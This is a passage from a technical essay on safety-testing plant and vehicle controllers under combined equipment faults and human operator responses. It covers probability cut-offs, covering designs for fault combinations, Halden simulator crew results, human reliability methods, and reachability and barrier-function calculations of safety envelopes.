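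### Leaving out the improbable

Aviation has long used probability to decide which combinations of faults to discard. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance since replaced, the FAA told designers to assume further failures in the same flight, detected or latent, unless their joint probability with the first was "extremely improbable". That phrase usually means a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from allowing one accident per ten million flight hours from all aircraft systems combined, then dividing that rate by an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each be fatal.

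If two redundant channels each fail at a rate of 0.00001 per hour, each has a 0.0001 probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.0001², or one in 100 million per flight. That averages one in a billion per hour, so a designer could just about justify leaving the pair out of the tests.

Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel. The probability of losing both from a shared cause is then 0.05 × 0.0001, or five in a million, which is 500 times the independent figure. The 5% is an assumption, but even at 0.1%, joint failures from a shared cause would be ten times as likely as independent ones. For training defects in two copies of one network, the share is 100% because both copies have the same defects.

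The calculation also assumes that both channels were working at take-off. If the second is a standby that mechanics check only every 1,000 hours, it could have failed long before then. PTC's *SAE Fault Tree Calculations* lists maintenance check intervals among the factors that determine how long a latent fault can go unnoticed. The probability that the standby has failed rises from zero after a check to about 0.01 just before the next, and averages 0.005. Multiplying this average by the main channel's failure probability of 0.0001 gives one in two million.

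| Assumption | Calculation | Probability of losing both in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, both working at take-off | 0.0001 × 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million |
| Independent, standby checked every 1,000 hours | 0.0001 × 0.005 | 1 in 2 million |
| 5% of failures have a shared cause | 0.05 × 0.0001 | 1 in 200,000 |

With both problems present, the total is about 5.5 in a million. Checking the standby every 100 hours would reduce the latent part to a tenth but would not change the shared part.

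If mechanics check two parts for latent faults at the same time, multiplying the average probabilities of the two faults underestimates the average probability that both are present. Both parts are most likely to have failed in the last hours before the check. The average is a third of the worst-case product, while multiplying the two averages gives a quarter. As a rough rule, the engineering website MathPages uses a factor of 1/(n + 1) for n latent components.

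Applying a cut-off to each combination separately can also discard too much risk in total. If all 153 pairs each had a probability just under one in a billion per hour, their total would be about 1.5 in ten million, which is more than the whole aircraft's allowance. Equipment failure rates are also a poor guide to how often people respond late. If one crew in ten responds late, a fault followed by a late response is only ten times rarer than the fault itself, so that combination will often belong on the list even when the same fault paired with a second equipment fault does not.

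### Shared causes and physical coupling

A tester can choose combinations of faults by looking for what components share, such as a power supply, a cooling-water main, a software version, a room or a maintenance crew. The tester then removes the shared item in a single run, so that everything that depends on it fails together. If losing one electrical supply stops five pumps, that run covers a five-fault combination that nobody would have picked out of the 8,568 possible groups of five. This method works only if the tester knows about the shared cause, and nobody at NASA had thought of the X-15's wingtip experiment as a shared cause of faults.

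Analysts can also shorten the list by testing only pairs of faults that are physically coupled. Two faults are coupled if they change the same stored quantity or if one removes the remedy for the other. For example, a leak and a stopped pump can both change the level in a drum. If an analyst can sort the 18 mechanisms into three groups of six, with strong coupling inside each group and little between groups, each group has 15 pairs, so 45 of the 153 pairs remain.

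The 108 discarded pairs are uncoupled only on the pipework diagram. A learned controller that reads every sensor can carry a disturbance from one group to another, because a false temperature reading at one end of the plant may change the controller's command to a valve at the other end. Operators also couple faults, because an alarm from a harmless fault distracts them from a dangerous one, as happened to the 737 MAX crews. The analyst should therefore add the couplings through the controller and the operators to the diagram before discarding any pairs.

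### Putting several faults in one run

A tester can also keep all the pairs and cover several in each run. A run with faults A, B and C contains the pairs AB, AC and BC. Finding the fewest runs that cover every pair is a problem in covering designs, which mathematicians have studied for decades. Gordon and Stinson, in *Coverings*, write C(v, k, t) for the smallest number of groups of k items, drawn from v items, so that every set of t items appears in at least one group.

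The Schönheim bound gives a lower limit on the number of runs needed to test every pair of the 18 faults. A run with three faults pairs each one with two others. Each fault must be paired with 17 others, so it must appear in at least nine runs. That makes at least 162 appearances across the 18 faults, and at three per run, they require at least 54 runs. Gordon and Stinson's results show that 54 runs are enough in this case.

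| Faults per run | Fewest runs that cover all 153 pairs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 153 |
| 3 | 54 |
| 4 | 27 |
| 5 | 18 |

Covering all 816 triples with four faults per run takes 207 runs. Testers can generate a list of runs with software or look one up. *New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995) describes a simple method that repeatedly picks the group containing the most uncovered sets, and the *La Jolla Coverings Repository* (2026) holds the best known designs for up to 99 items.

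Varying the onset times can make testing trios take more runs than testing pairs. With all 25 combinations of onset times and six operator responses, the 54 trios need 8,100 runs, compared with 4,590 for plain pairs. But a tester can cover the pairs with only five timings per trio, starting fault A at minute zero each time.

| Timing | B starts at minute | C starts at minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0 |
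| 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

Each of the three pairs now occurs once with each gap from −4 to +4 minutes, in steps of two. The total falls to 54 × 5 × 6 = 1,620 runs. If only the order of the faults matters, not the gap, the tester needs even fewer timings. There are 306 ordered pairs, and a run with three faults in sequence covers three of them, so the tester needs at least 102 sequences, before accounting for operator responses. *Sequence Covering and Packing Arrays* (Javed, 2024) studies such designs, which cover every possible order of a few events.

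Packing several faults into one run can cause masking, where one fault hides the effect of others. Suppose a run is meant to test a stopped product pump together with a second fault, and a drum leak is added as the third. The leak can drain the drum that the pump failure would have overfilled, so the tester never sees what the original pair would have done. A pass therefore proves less about a pair than a pass with those two faults alone. A failure is more useful, but the tester has to repeat the run with each pair and each single fault to learn which faults caused it.

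### Why on/off arrays fit badly

Software testers are more familiar with covering arrays, which can be applied to faults by giving each fault the value 0 (absent) or 1 (present). Each row of the array is a test run and each column is a fault. Every two columns must contain all four combinations, 00, 01, 10 and 11. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives a formula for the maximum number of columns in an array with n rows, which is the number of ways to choose ⌈n/2⌉ items from n − 1. Seven rows allow 15 columns and eight allow 35, so covering every pair of 18 faults takes eight runs.

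Eight runs is far fewer than 54, but the standard construction has one run with no faults and switches each fault on in four of the other seven, so those seven contain about ten faults each on average. A plant with ten simultaneous faults will probably trip within moments whatever the controller does, and the tester will learn almost nothing about any pair. The array is efficient because it gives "on" and "off" equal weight, which suits a software option but not a fault that is nearly always absent. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) shows the same balance in constrained arrays, where columns with no constraints of their own can be half zeros and half ones.

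*Covering Arrays with Row Limit* (2012) introduced a hybrid that limits how many factors a row may contain, which is closer to what fault testing needs. Ordinary covering arrays are still a good way to vary conditions that always have a value, such as feed rate, product target and outside temperature, when testing a list of faults chosen by other means.

### How many faults are enough?

The best-known evidence for stopping at small combinations comes from software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each failure. Among 109 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than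 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. In 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, they also found no failure that needed more than a handful of conditions.

NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, now calls this the interaction rule. According to its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, but testing to that level does not guarantee finding every defect. The medical study had to leave out 233 of 342 recalls because the records lacked detail, and those could well include the more complicated failures. Testing pairs also worked much less well on some software. When other researchers tested the planner on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, pairs of inputs revealed only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

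A better reason to doubt that the rule carries over to physical faults is that they combine differently from conditions in software. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a failure that occurs if the pressure is below 10 and the volume above 300. A programmer writes such a condition into a branch of the code, and programmers rarely write branches with seven conditions. Physical faults mostly combine by using up a shared margin. If a plant can absorb a disturbance of ten units and each fault uses three, any three faults are harmless and the fourth causes a trip. With a margin of five units, two faults are enough, and with 20 it takes seven. The number of faults needed depends on how close to its limits the plant is running, which is a good reason to test at full load.

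Timing weakens the analogy further. Kuhn and his co-authors warned in 2004 that the approach might work less well for real-time software and other programs that depend on sequences of events. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff found in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors* (2016) that bugs which depend partly on indirect factors tend to need more factors to trigger them. A controller running during a plant emergency is exposed to both sequences of events and indirect factors. A trained network may also have no short branch condition to find, since its output can depend on all its inputs at once.

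NIST would count two faults, the delay between them and the operator's response as four factors, and the feed rate as a fifth. So even where the rule holds, it does not show that testing combinations of two faults, or of six, is enough. It better supports varying the circumstances around a pair of faults than testing the pair alone.

### A list of manageable size

Combining these methods can offset the weaknesses of each. A tester would begin with the shared-cause runs and keep all of them, however many components each one disables. If the 18 mechanisms do fall into three coupled groups of six, the tester would also run each of the 45 pairs within the groups without a third fault, which could mask the result. Testing every pair with each of the five delays and six responses takes 1,350 runs.

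The 108 pairs between groups are less likely to interact, so testing several of them in one run is less risky. A trio with one fault from each group covers three such pairs, and a six-by-six Latin square gives 36 trios that cover all 108 exactly once. Testing each trio with all five timings and six responses adds 1,080 runs. Covering all 153 pairs then takes 2,430 runs, just over half of the original 4,590.

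The groups contain only 60 triples, which take 9,000 runs to test with every delay and response. At a minute per run, the whole programme takes about eight days on one computer, not counting the shared-cause runs. It leaves out 720 triples that combine faults from different groups, but an automated search can check those for problems.

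## Describing what operators will plausibly do

The run counts above allow six operator responses for each combination of faults, but the tester still has to choose them. The responses worth testing are those that a trained person would have a reason to choose, given what the displays showed at the time. Assuming a prompt, correct response repeats the mistake behind the 737 MAX assessment, and letting the operator open and close valves at random produces many failures that no crew would ever cause.

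### Procedures and task analysis

Written procedures are the natural starting point because they list the commands in order and the readings that should prompt them. An operator may follow a procedure on time, follow it late, miss a step, or correctly follow the procedure for the wrong fault. In the acetone plant, an operator who notices the stopped product pump but not the leaking reflux drum will probably start the standby pump, which draws liquid from a drum that is already losing it. A tester can find such cases by listing pairs of faults with similar early symptoms and applying each fault's procedure to the other.

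Task analysis fills in details that the procedure leaves out by breaking a job into what the person has to notice, decide and do, and estimating how long each part takes. To start a standby pump, for example, an operator has to notice the alarm, check the drum level, find the right control, give the command and confirm that liquid is flowing. Each step can go wrong separately, and an operator who skips the last one may not notice that the pump failed to start.

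The analysis has to include the automation when the operator works alongside it. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) draw the person's and the machine's activities in parallel lanes, mark every point where information crosses between them, and ask what could go wrong there. Their example is a hypothetical tool that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. If the controller can't understand a recommendation in time, they might plausibly ignore the tool from then on or accept its advice without understanding it. Tests of a learned controller that gives advice should include both responses. An incident in 2023 inspired the example, but the method only identifies possible responses and provides no evidence of how often people choose either one.

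### Fourteen crews at Halden

Simulator records show what crews do, and some of the most detailed come from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each faced two accidents, once in a plain version and once with complications, on a full-scale simulator of a pressurised-water reactor with conventional automation. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, from the NRC, gives the overall results.

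The first accident was a ruptured tube in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor passes through thin tubes and boils the separate water around them. Reactor water leaked through the rupture into the steam side, and the crew had to work out which of three generators was leaking and isolate it. In the simple version, radiation alarms pointed to the leak. In the complicated version, a steam pipe had also broken and the radiation readings were missing, so the main clue was the rising water level in one generator.

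The second accident was a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. If the crew cannot restore it, they have to cool the reactor directly by opening relief valves and injecting cold water, a procedure called bleed and feed.

| Task | Crews that failed, plain version | Crews that failed, complicated version |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the leaking generator in time | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
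| Reduce reactor pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators dry out | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

(Simulator problems reduced the second accident to ten crews.)

*International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009), the report on the first phase, gives the times for the isolation task. In the plain version, crews took between 10 and 21 minutes, with a median of 15, against a limit of 20. In the complicated version, they took between 20 and 45 minutes, with a median of about 26, against a limit of 25. Every crew eventually isolated the right generator, so a failure here means that a crew exceeded the time limit.

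The crews also took different routes. The emergency procedure called for a radiation check, but the closed steam lines kept radiation from reaching the instruments. Most crews did not consider this, so they moved on when they found nothing. Only five of the fourteen found a procedural step that led them to the right place or confirmed their decision to go there. Most of the others used the water level to work out where to go. The slowest crew went into a procedure for ending the emergency injection, returned to the beginning, and changed course only when it found a radiation reading.

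Complications did not always make the operators' tasks harder. In the plain version, four crews released steam so fast to cool the reactor that an automatic protection closed the steam lines, and three of them did not immediately realise what had happened. In the complicated version the lines were already closed, so nobody could make that mistake. A tester who assumes that every added fault makes every task harder will get some operator responses wrong.

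The clearest result comes from the complicated tube rupture, in which a relief valve stayed slightly open after the crew had used it to reduce the pressure. The crew had five minutes to close a second valve behind it. Seven crews saw an indicator showing the relief valve closed, and all of them failed. The other seven saw it showing open and all succeeded, although the leak was the same. Five minutes was a severe limit, since clearer signs of the leak appeared later, but the comparison tested real crews with the same kind of misleading valve indication as at Three Mile Island.

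The bleed-and-feed results show why a tester needs more than a count of successes. The procedure required crews to start when the levels in two generators fell below 12%, but two of the three gauges were faulty, so the crews would never see this. Only one of the three successful crews recognised the problem, after its reactor operator noticed the odd readings and persuaded the supervisor. That crew had extra time only because it had been slow at an earlier step. The other two had unintentionally raised the reactor pressure, which met a different criterion for starting. Two of the seven late crews had suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore the normal water supply. All seven started bleed and feed between 4 and 24 minutes after the generators ran dry, within the 25 minutes that the study allowed before core damage.

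These failure rates do not transfer directly to other plants. The crews all came from one power station, worked in threes rather than their usual larger teams, and used screens instead of the panels they were accustomed to. Some time limits were based on trainers' expectations rather than the plant's physical limits. The kinds of response transfer better: trusting a false indicator, persisting with a repair that cannot work, or reaching the right action for the wrong reason.

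### Incident reports

Real incidents involve pressures that a simulator study leaves out, such as a flight schedule or a valve that someone left closed last week. To use an incident report, the tester extracts what the person could see, what they did, how long they took and whether they undid it. Statistics on "human error" contain none of this. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that human failure causes between 50% and 90% of accidents, depending on the industry, but warns that the label tends to hide the underlying causes. Near-miss reports are particularly useful because they include some of the rescues that accident records omit.

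### From a description to a probability

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that people will fail at a defined task, usually so that analysts can include it in a fault tree alongside equipment failures. SPAR-H, a widely used method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, starts with a base probability of 0.01 for failing to diagnose a situation and 0.001 for failing to carry out an action. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, training and experience, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, and M is the product of the eight multipliers.

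With one or two adverse factors, the failure probability is the base probability p₀ times M. With three or more, that product could exceed 1, so SPAR-H uses

p = p₀M / (p₀(M − 1) + 1).

Suppose two analysts assess the diagnosis in Halden's complicated tube rupture. The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from the study.

| Factor | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | Poor, × 10 | Missing or misleading, × 50 |
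| Complexity | Moderate, × 2 | High, × 5 |
| Stress | High, × 2 | High, × 2 |
| Product M | 40 | 500 |
| Probability of failed diagnosis | 0.29 | 0.83 |

The action adds 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 to each analyst's estimate, which hardly changes it. Half of the real crews were late, so the true value may lie between the two estimates, but the analysts had the same facts and their estimates differ by almost a factor of three. Lois and colleagues point out that SPAR-H describes what to consider when rating a factor but gives no fixed reference points for the scale.

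For the plain version, with every factor at its normal level, SPAR-H gives a probability of 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. One crew in fourteen was late, a rate of about 0.07. This is only weak evidence that the estimate is too low, because if the true probability were 0.011, at least one of fourteen crews would be late about 14% of the time (1 − 0.989¹⁴).

Analysts have to define a task before they can apply SPAR-H, and they most naturally define it as a step that a crew might omit. Xiao and colleagues distinguish these errors of omission from errors of commission, in which someone takes an incorrect or unnecessary action. The operators at Three Mile Island made an error of commission when they cut back the emergency injection.

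ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), also developed for the NRC, approaches errors of commission by asking when a harmful action would look right. The analyst picks an unsafe act, then searches for plant conditions, misleading displays and habits from training that would make a competent crew choose it. ATHEANA calls this combination an error-forcing context. In its simplest form, the calculation is

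P(error) = P(context) × P(unsafe act given the context).

Suppose the acetone plant's pressure gauge reads low in 1% of pressure disturbances, and half of the operators who see the low reading close the vent. Across all disturbances, the probability of this error is 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 200. In a compound-fault test, however, the tester has already made the gauge faulty, so the relevant probability is one half, and the error belongs in the test even though it is rare overall.

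### How well the methods predicted the crews

The Halden study mainly tested these methods. Thirteen teams of analysts received descriptions of the scenarios, the procedures and the crews' training, and predicted the failure probabilities without seeing the results. On average they recognised which tasks would be hardest. But the NRC found that, even without the highest and lowest estimate for each task, their predictions differed by up to a factor of 100 for the tube rupture and by about a factor of ten or slightly more for the loss of water supply. No method consistently overestimated or consistently underestimated the probabilities.

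Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. One estimated a 0.025 probability that a crew would miss the leaking relief valve with the false indicator, but all seven crews missed it. That team had assumed that a crew following the emergency procedures would already have diagnosed the problem, but the procedures required crews to keep interpreting the state of the plant as they went along.

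The opposite error appeared in the recovery from late bleed and feed. Analysts commonly assume that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. The same team put the probability of a second failure at 0.312, but none of the seven crews failed again. Once the generators had run dry, the faulty gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault easier to recognise. A simulated operator should therefore be able to change their mind when new evidence appears.

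Small samples limit how firmly anyone can judge the predictions. With no failures among fourteen crews, the NRC's 90% range for the failure probability ran from 0.0001 to 0.13. The evidence is much stronger for the hard tasks, which matter most for compound faults. An estimate forty times too low could lead a tester to discard a response that the test needed. Human reliability analysis is safer for generating and ranking responses than for ruling them out.

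### How long people take

In several countries, nuclear designers follow a thirty-minute rule, under which automatic systems must keep the plant safe for half an hour without help from the control room. The rule keeps designers from relying on a very quick response, but some crews need longer. In Halden's complicated tube rupture, three of the fourteen crews took at least 30 minutes to isolate the steam generator, so a controller that kept the plant safe for exactly half an hour would have left them no margin.

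Car makers more often test ordinary people. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, rates a hazard partly by controllability, meaning the share of drivers who could avoid harm. A hazard is "normally controllable" if at least 90% could. In a common test, 20 drivers experience the fault and all of them must cope. If only 85% of all drivers could cope, 20 out of 20 would succeed with probability 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, so a perfect result supports the claim that at least 85% could cope, at the usual 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 90% takes 29 drivers without a failure, and supporting 99% takes 299.

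A driver who is already steering has an advantage over one who has been watching automation do it. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control. The median was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers had only been watching the road, but times ranged from 2 to almost 26 seconds. The median rose to about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. That extra second and a half matches the delay of the late driver near the cliff. The times do not apply directly to an emergency, because the requests to take over were not urgent and people generally respond faster when they can see danger.

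*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes a similar difference among people who supervise autonomous ships from shore. Some operators follow the incoming information and decide whether to take over, while others stay on standby until the system signals that it needs help, and must then work out the situation before acting. The review finds that unsafe human commands are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

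Testers should also measure the operator's delay from the first cue a person could notice, rather than from the onset of the fault, because an adaptive controller can hide a fault. If a valve sticks at minute zero and the first visible deviation comes at minute six, a crew that takes five minutes to respond acts at minute eleven.

### Writing a response as a test input

A simulation of an operator response, such as starting the standby pump, must specify the trigger, delay, action, persistence and reversal. The trigger is the display, sound or message that prompts the action, and it may differ from the fault. The delay is a distribution because crews respond at different speeds. The action includes how far and how fast the operator can move the equipment. Persistence is how long the operator maintains the action, and reversal is what would make them undo it.

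The entry below encodes the response to the stopped product pump when the drum is also leaking.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Faults | The reflux drum starts leaking at minute 0; the product pump stops at minute 4 |
| Trigger | The pump alarm at minute 4; the operator has not recognised the leak |
| Operator's belief | The pump has failed and the drum is sound |
| Delay after trigger | Median 5 minutes; test at 3.8, 5 and 8.7 minutes |
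| Action | Start the standby product pump at normal speed; no power to override a protective trip |
| Persistence | Leave the pump running at least until the drum's low-level alarm |
| Reversal | Either stop the pump 2 minutes after that alarm, or never stop it |
| Evidence | Pump procedure for the action; Halden for the spread of delays; median and reversal time assumed |

The spread of the delays comes from Halden's complicated tube rupture scenario, where the fastest crew took about 0.77 times the median and the slowest about 1.73 times. With an assumed median of five minutes, the delays range from 3.8 to 8.7 minutes. Using the spread from reactor crews is a stopgap, and measurements from the plant's own drills should replace both it and the assumed median.

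A fast operator may do more harm here than a slow one, although testers usually worry about slow operators. Starting the standby pump should make the plant trip on low drum level sooner than the leak alone would, unless the level controller cuts the flow. The earlier the pump starts, the more liquid it removes. Each entry therefore needs both the fast and slow ends of the distribution of response times.

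Three delays combined with two reversals give six runs. A seventh, in which the operator does nothing, is worth adding because another crew could be slower than all fourteen. If crews are interchangeable, the chance that the next one is slower is one in fifteen. The earlier run counts allowed six responses for each fault pair, but this entry alone needs seven, so those totals are probably too low for any pair with several plausible responses.

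### Simulated operators

The simplest simulated operator is a script that carries out an entry like the one above. It is easy to run and repeatable, and an outsider can read exactly what it will do. The Halden researchers used a human version, in which an expert in the gallery played the field operators over the telephone, with a planned level of difficulty for each job. A script needs little validation as software, but someone still has to show that real people behave that way.

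A statistical operator draws its delays and actions from recorded behaviour, and it can fail badly outside the conditions that produced the data. A model fitted to the Halden times for the plain tube rupture would have given delays of 10 to 21 minutes, but the delays in the complicated version were 20 to 45 minutes. Such a model is reasonable for interpolating between similar events, but the data give little support for applying it to a new combination of faults.

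Cognitive models are meant to cover new combinations by simulating how a person perceives, remembers and decides. One of them, IDAC, represents how the members of a control-room crew handle information and make decisions. A model like this could, in principle, reproduce a crew that is too absorbed in restoring the water supply to question a gauge. But somebody has to set its many parameters, and Xiao and colleagues still list scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent problems. Matching a few recorded scenarios is useful evidence, but a model with enough adjustable parameters can match them even if it misrepresents how the crew thinks.

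Language models can read the procedures and alarms directly and choose an action without a hand-built model of the crew, but they appear to be the least validated way to simulate people. The acetone-plant tests by Vyas and Mercangöz measured how well language models manage faults, not whether they make the same mistakes as people at the same rates. A model that manages faults well may still simulate a crew poorly. The tests also paused the plant's clock, so they provide no response delays to compare with a person's.

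A fair test would run a language model through the complicated tube rupture many times and check whether about half the runs finish late, whether the runs take as many different routes as the crews did, and whether changing the valve indicator changes the outcome. The Halden reports have been public for years, so a model may have learned the answers from them, and the tester would need unpublished crew records. Until someone runs such a test, language-model operators are more useful for suggesting responses the analyst missed than for estimating how likely those responses are.

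### When the list can never be complete

One could object that no list will ever cover everything operators might do, and the Halden crews' behaviour supports this. One crew started the emergency injection by hand, outside the procedures, because it felt that this would lead to a more controlled situation, a reason few analysts would have written down in advance.

The tester does not need to predict why the crew acts, however. The crew can only switch injection on or off at some moment during the event, so a controller that keeps the plant safe for every possible switching time is safe for this crew too. A switch that can be set once a minute for 15 minutes has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible sequences. Instead of listing them all, an analyst can set bounds on what the switch can do and how often it can change. The calculations in the next section treat human commands as bounded inputs in this way.

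The bounds must cover everything operators can actually do. If an operator can bypass a protective trip with a key, a limit that relies on the trip does not cover that operator. With wide bounds, however, the envelope may shrink to nothing, because someone with full control of every valve can defeat almost any controller. Designers can then narrow operators' authority with interlocks, rate limits or a second person's approval, but these restrictions could also block a rescue that nobody anticipated. Lists of plausible responses help designers decide what to restrict, since they show which powers operators need and when.

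## Computing the envelope when faults and human commands act together

Operators and faults both change a plant's behaviour from outside the controller. Once an analyst has bounded what each can do, a single calculation can cover both. The resulting envelope is often much smaller than one would expect from the envelopes computed for each fault and human action separately.

### Some rule, every disturbance

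The plant's state x changes at the rate ẋ = f(x, u, d), where u is the controller's command and d is everything the controller does not choose, including faults and human commands. K is the set of safe states, U is the set of permitted commands, and D is the set of disturbances the analyst considers. The safety envelope E(D) is the largest set of starting states from which some control rule, using only commands in U, keeps the plant in K at every later moment for every disturbance in D.

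"Some" comes before "every" because the engineer has to choose the rule before anyone knows which disturbance will occur, although the rule may react to measurements. Reversing the order would allow a different rule for each fault, chosen with advance knowledge of which part will break.

The definition treats faults and operator commands as adversarial, though it doesn't assume that operators intend harm. A state belongs to the envelope only if the controller, starting from that state, keeps the plant safe under every permitted combination of faults and commands.

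Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the envelope by working backwards from failure. Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Aircraft Autolander Safety Analysis Through Optimal Control-Based Reach Set Computation*, applied it to landing aircraft in 2007. The analyst first picks a function J₀(x) that is positive in the safe set and zero or negative outside it. For a car approaching a cliff, J₀ can be the distance to the edge. A computer then solves

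∂J/∂t + min(0, H(x, p)) = 0, with J(x, 0) = J₀(x) and H(x, p) = max over u of p·f(x, u).

The vector p contains the slopes of J with respect to each state variable. The product p·f is the rate at which J changes as the plant moves, and the maximum selects the safest command. Time runs backwards from zero, so J at t = −10 seconds is the smallest value of J₀ that the plant will reach in the next ten seconds if the controller always gives the safest command. The "min" prevents J from recovering, because a car that has gone over the edge has still failed even if it is far from the edge later. The envelope is the set of states where J stays positive however far back the calculation runs.

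The braking car is simple enough to check by hand. Its state is its distance s from the edge and its speed v, and its brakes can slow it at any rate u between 0 and b. A candidate for J is s − v²/(2b). Its slopes are 1 for distance and −v/b for speed, so p·f = −v + uv/b. Full braking, u = b, gives the largest value, zero. J has therefore stopped changing, and the envelope's boundary lies where J = 0, which is where s equals the stopping distance v²/(2b).

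To include a disturbance, the analyst replaces the maximum with max over u of min over d, so that the controller maximizes J while the disturbance minimizes it. Bayen and colleagues point out that their framework covers such games between competing inputs. They contrast it with simulating from many sampled starting states, which gives no guarantee about the states in between.

Faults and people enter this calculation in different places.

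| Event | Change to the calculation |
|---|---|
| Loss of control authority | The range U shrinks |
| Biased measurement | The plant behaves as before, but the command must be safe for every state that could have produced the reading |
| Changed dynamics, such as a leak | A different f replaces the old one |
| Bounded human command | The command becomes part of d, with a limit on its size |
| Delayed human response | A clock becomes part of the state, because what happens next depends on how much of the delay remains |
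| Human mode switch | The plant acquires another set of equations and limits, and the operator decides when to change over |

### A car with three problems

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an edge, and its controller starts braking when the distance sensor shows a chosen margin. With working brakes that slow it at 4 m/s², the car needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop.

Three things can go wrong. The brakes may lose half their force, so the car needs 20²/(2 × 2) = 100 metres to stop. The sensor may overstate the distance by 20 metres, so braking has to start when it shows 70 metres. Or the driver may press the accelerator when the controller starts to brake, overriding it for two seconds and speeding up at 1 m/s². The car then travels 42 metres, reaches 22 m/s, and needs another 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5 metres to stop, for a total of 102.5 metres.

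The general formula for the sensor reading at which braking must start is

R = c + (vτ + ½aτ²) + (v + aτ)²/(2b),

where c is the sensor's error, τ is how long the driver overrides the brakes, a is the acceleration during that time, and b is the braking that remains.

| What goes wrong | Reading needed | Is 110 m enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 m | Yes |
| Sensor error | 70 m | Yes |
| Half braking | 100 m | Yes |
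| Driver accelerates | 102.5 m | Yes |
| Half braking and sensor error | 120 m | No |
| Sensor error and driver accelerates | 122.5 m | No |
| Half braking and driver accelerates | 163 m | No |
| All three | 183 m | No |

A margin of 110 metres passes every single-fault test with at least 7.5 metres to spare, but it fails for every pair of problems. With all three problems, the car is actually 90 metres from the edge when the controller tries to brake. It has 48 metres left when the driver releases the accelerator, and it goes over the edge at about 17 m/s, not much below its starting speed.

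Adding the separate increases to the normal stopping distance gives 50 + 50 + 20 + 52.5 = 172.5 metres, which is 10.5 metres short of the actual combined stopping distance. The driver's extra speed adds 10.5 metres to the braking distance with healthy brakes, and halving the brakes doubles that to 21 metres. The sensor error is a fixed offset, so it adds the same 20 metres to every combination.

The same reasoning applies to any plant. Let D₁ and D₂ contain the disturbances for two separate faults, and let D₁₂ contain all of those plus the cases where both faults occur. A controller that handles everything in D₁₂ must handle each fault alone, so E(D₁₂) lies inside the overlap of E(D₁) and E(D₂). But a state in the overlap can be outside E(D₁₂), because both faults may reduce the same safety margin. At 20 m/s, the overlap of the car's three single-fault envelopes starts at 102.5 metres, while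 the compound-fault envelope starts at 183 metres.

The overlap can be too large even if only one fault ever occurs. Suppose a robot in a corridor has two position sensors, one of which has failed. The first sensor places the robot ten centimetres from the left wall, and the second places it ten centimetres from the right. If the robot knew which sensor to trust, it could steer away from the nearby wall. Without that knowledge, it has no response that is safe for both possible faults, because steering away from one wall may take it into the other.

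### Barrier functions

Solving for J over every possible state takes a great deal of computing. A control barrier function avoids this by starting from a candidate formula, h(x), that is positive inside the proposed envelope and zero on its boundary. The engineer then checks whether a suitable command always exists. For a plant whose behaviour is ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the barrier condition is

(∂h/∂x)(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

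The term ∂h/∂x gives the slopes of h, f(x) is how the plant moves without a command, and g(x)u is what the command adds, so the left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary but not to fall at all at the boundary, so the plant cannot cross it. Because u appears only in a linear term, a computer can find a suitable command many times a second, as many safety filters do.

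For the car with healthy brakes, take h = s − v²/8 and α(h) = 0.5h. At 20 m/s, the condition becomes −20 + 5u ≥ −0.5(s − 50). It requires no braking at 90 metres, braking of 3 m/s² at 60 metres, and the full 4 m/s² at 50 metres.

Now suppose the brakes have lost half their force and the engineer has not changed h. At 100 metres the car needs all its remaining braking at once, but the filter's condition holds even with no braking. The filter does not intervene until 90 metres, when the car can no longer stop in time. A filter with the wrong envelope can therefore make the car look safe, because every command it lets through satisfies its condition. For the damaged car, h has to be s − v²/4.

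Zhang, Li and Clark, in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems under Faults and Attacks*, put the damage into the condition. They multiply the command by a matrix Lⱼ that has a 1 for each working actuator and a 0 for each dead one:

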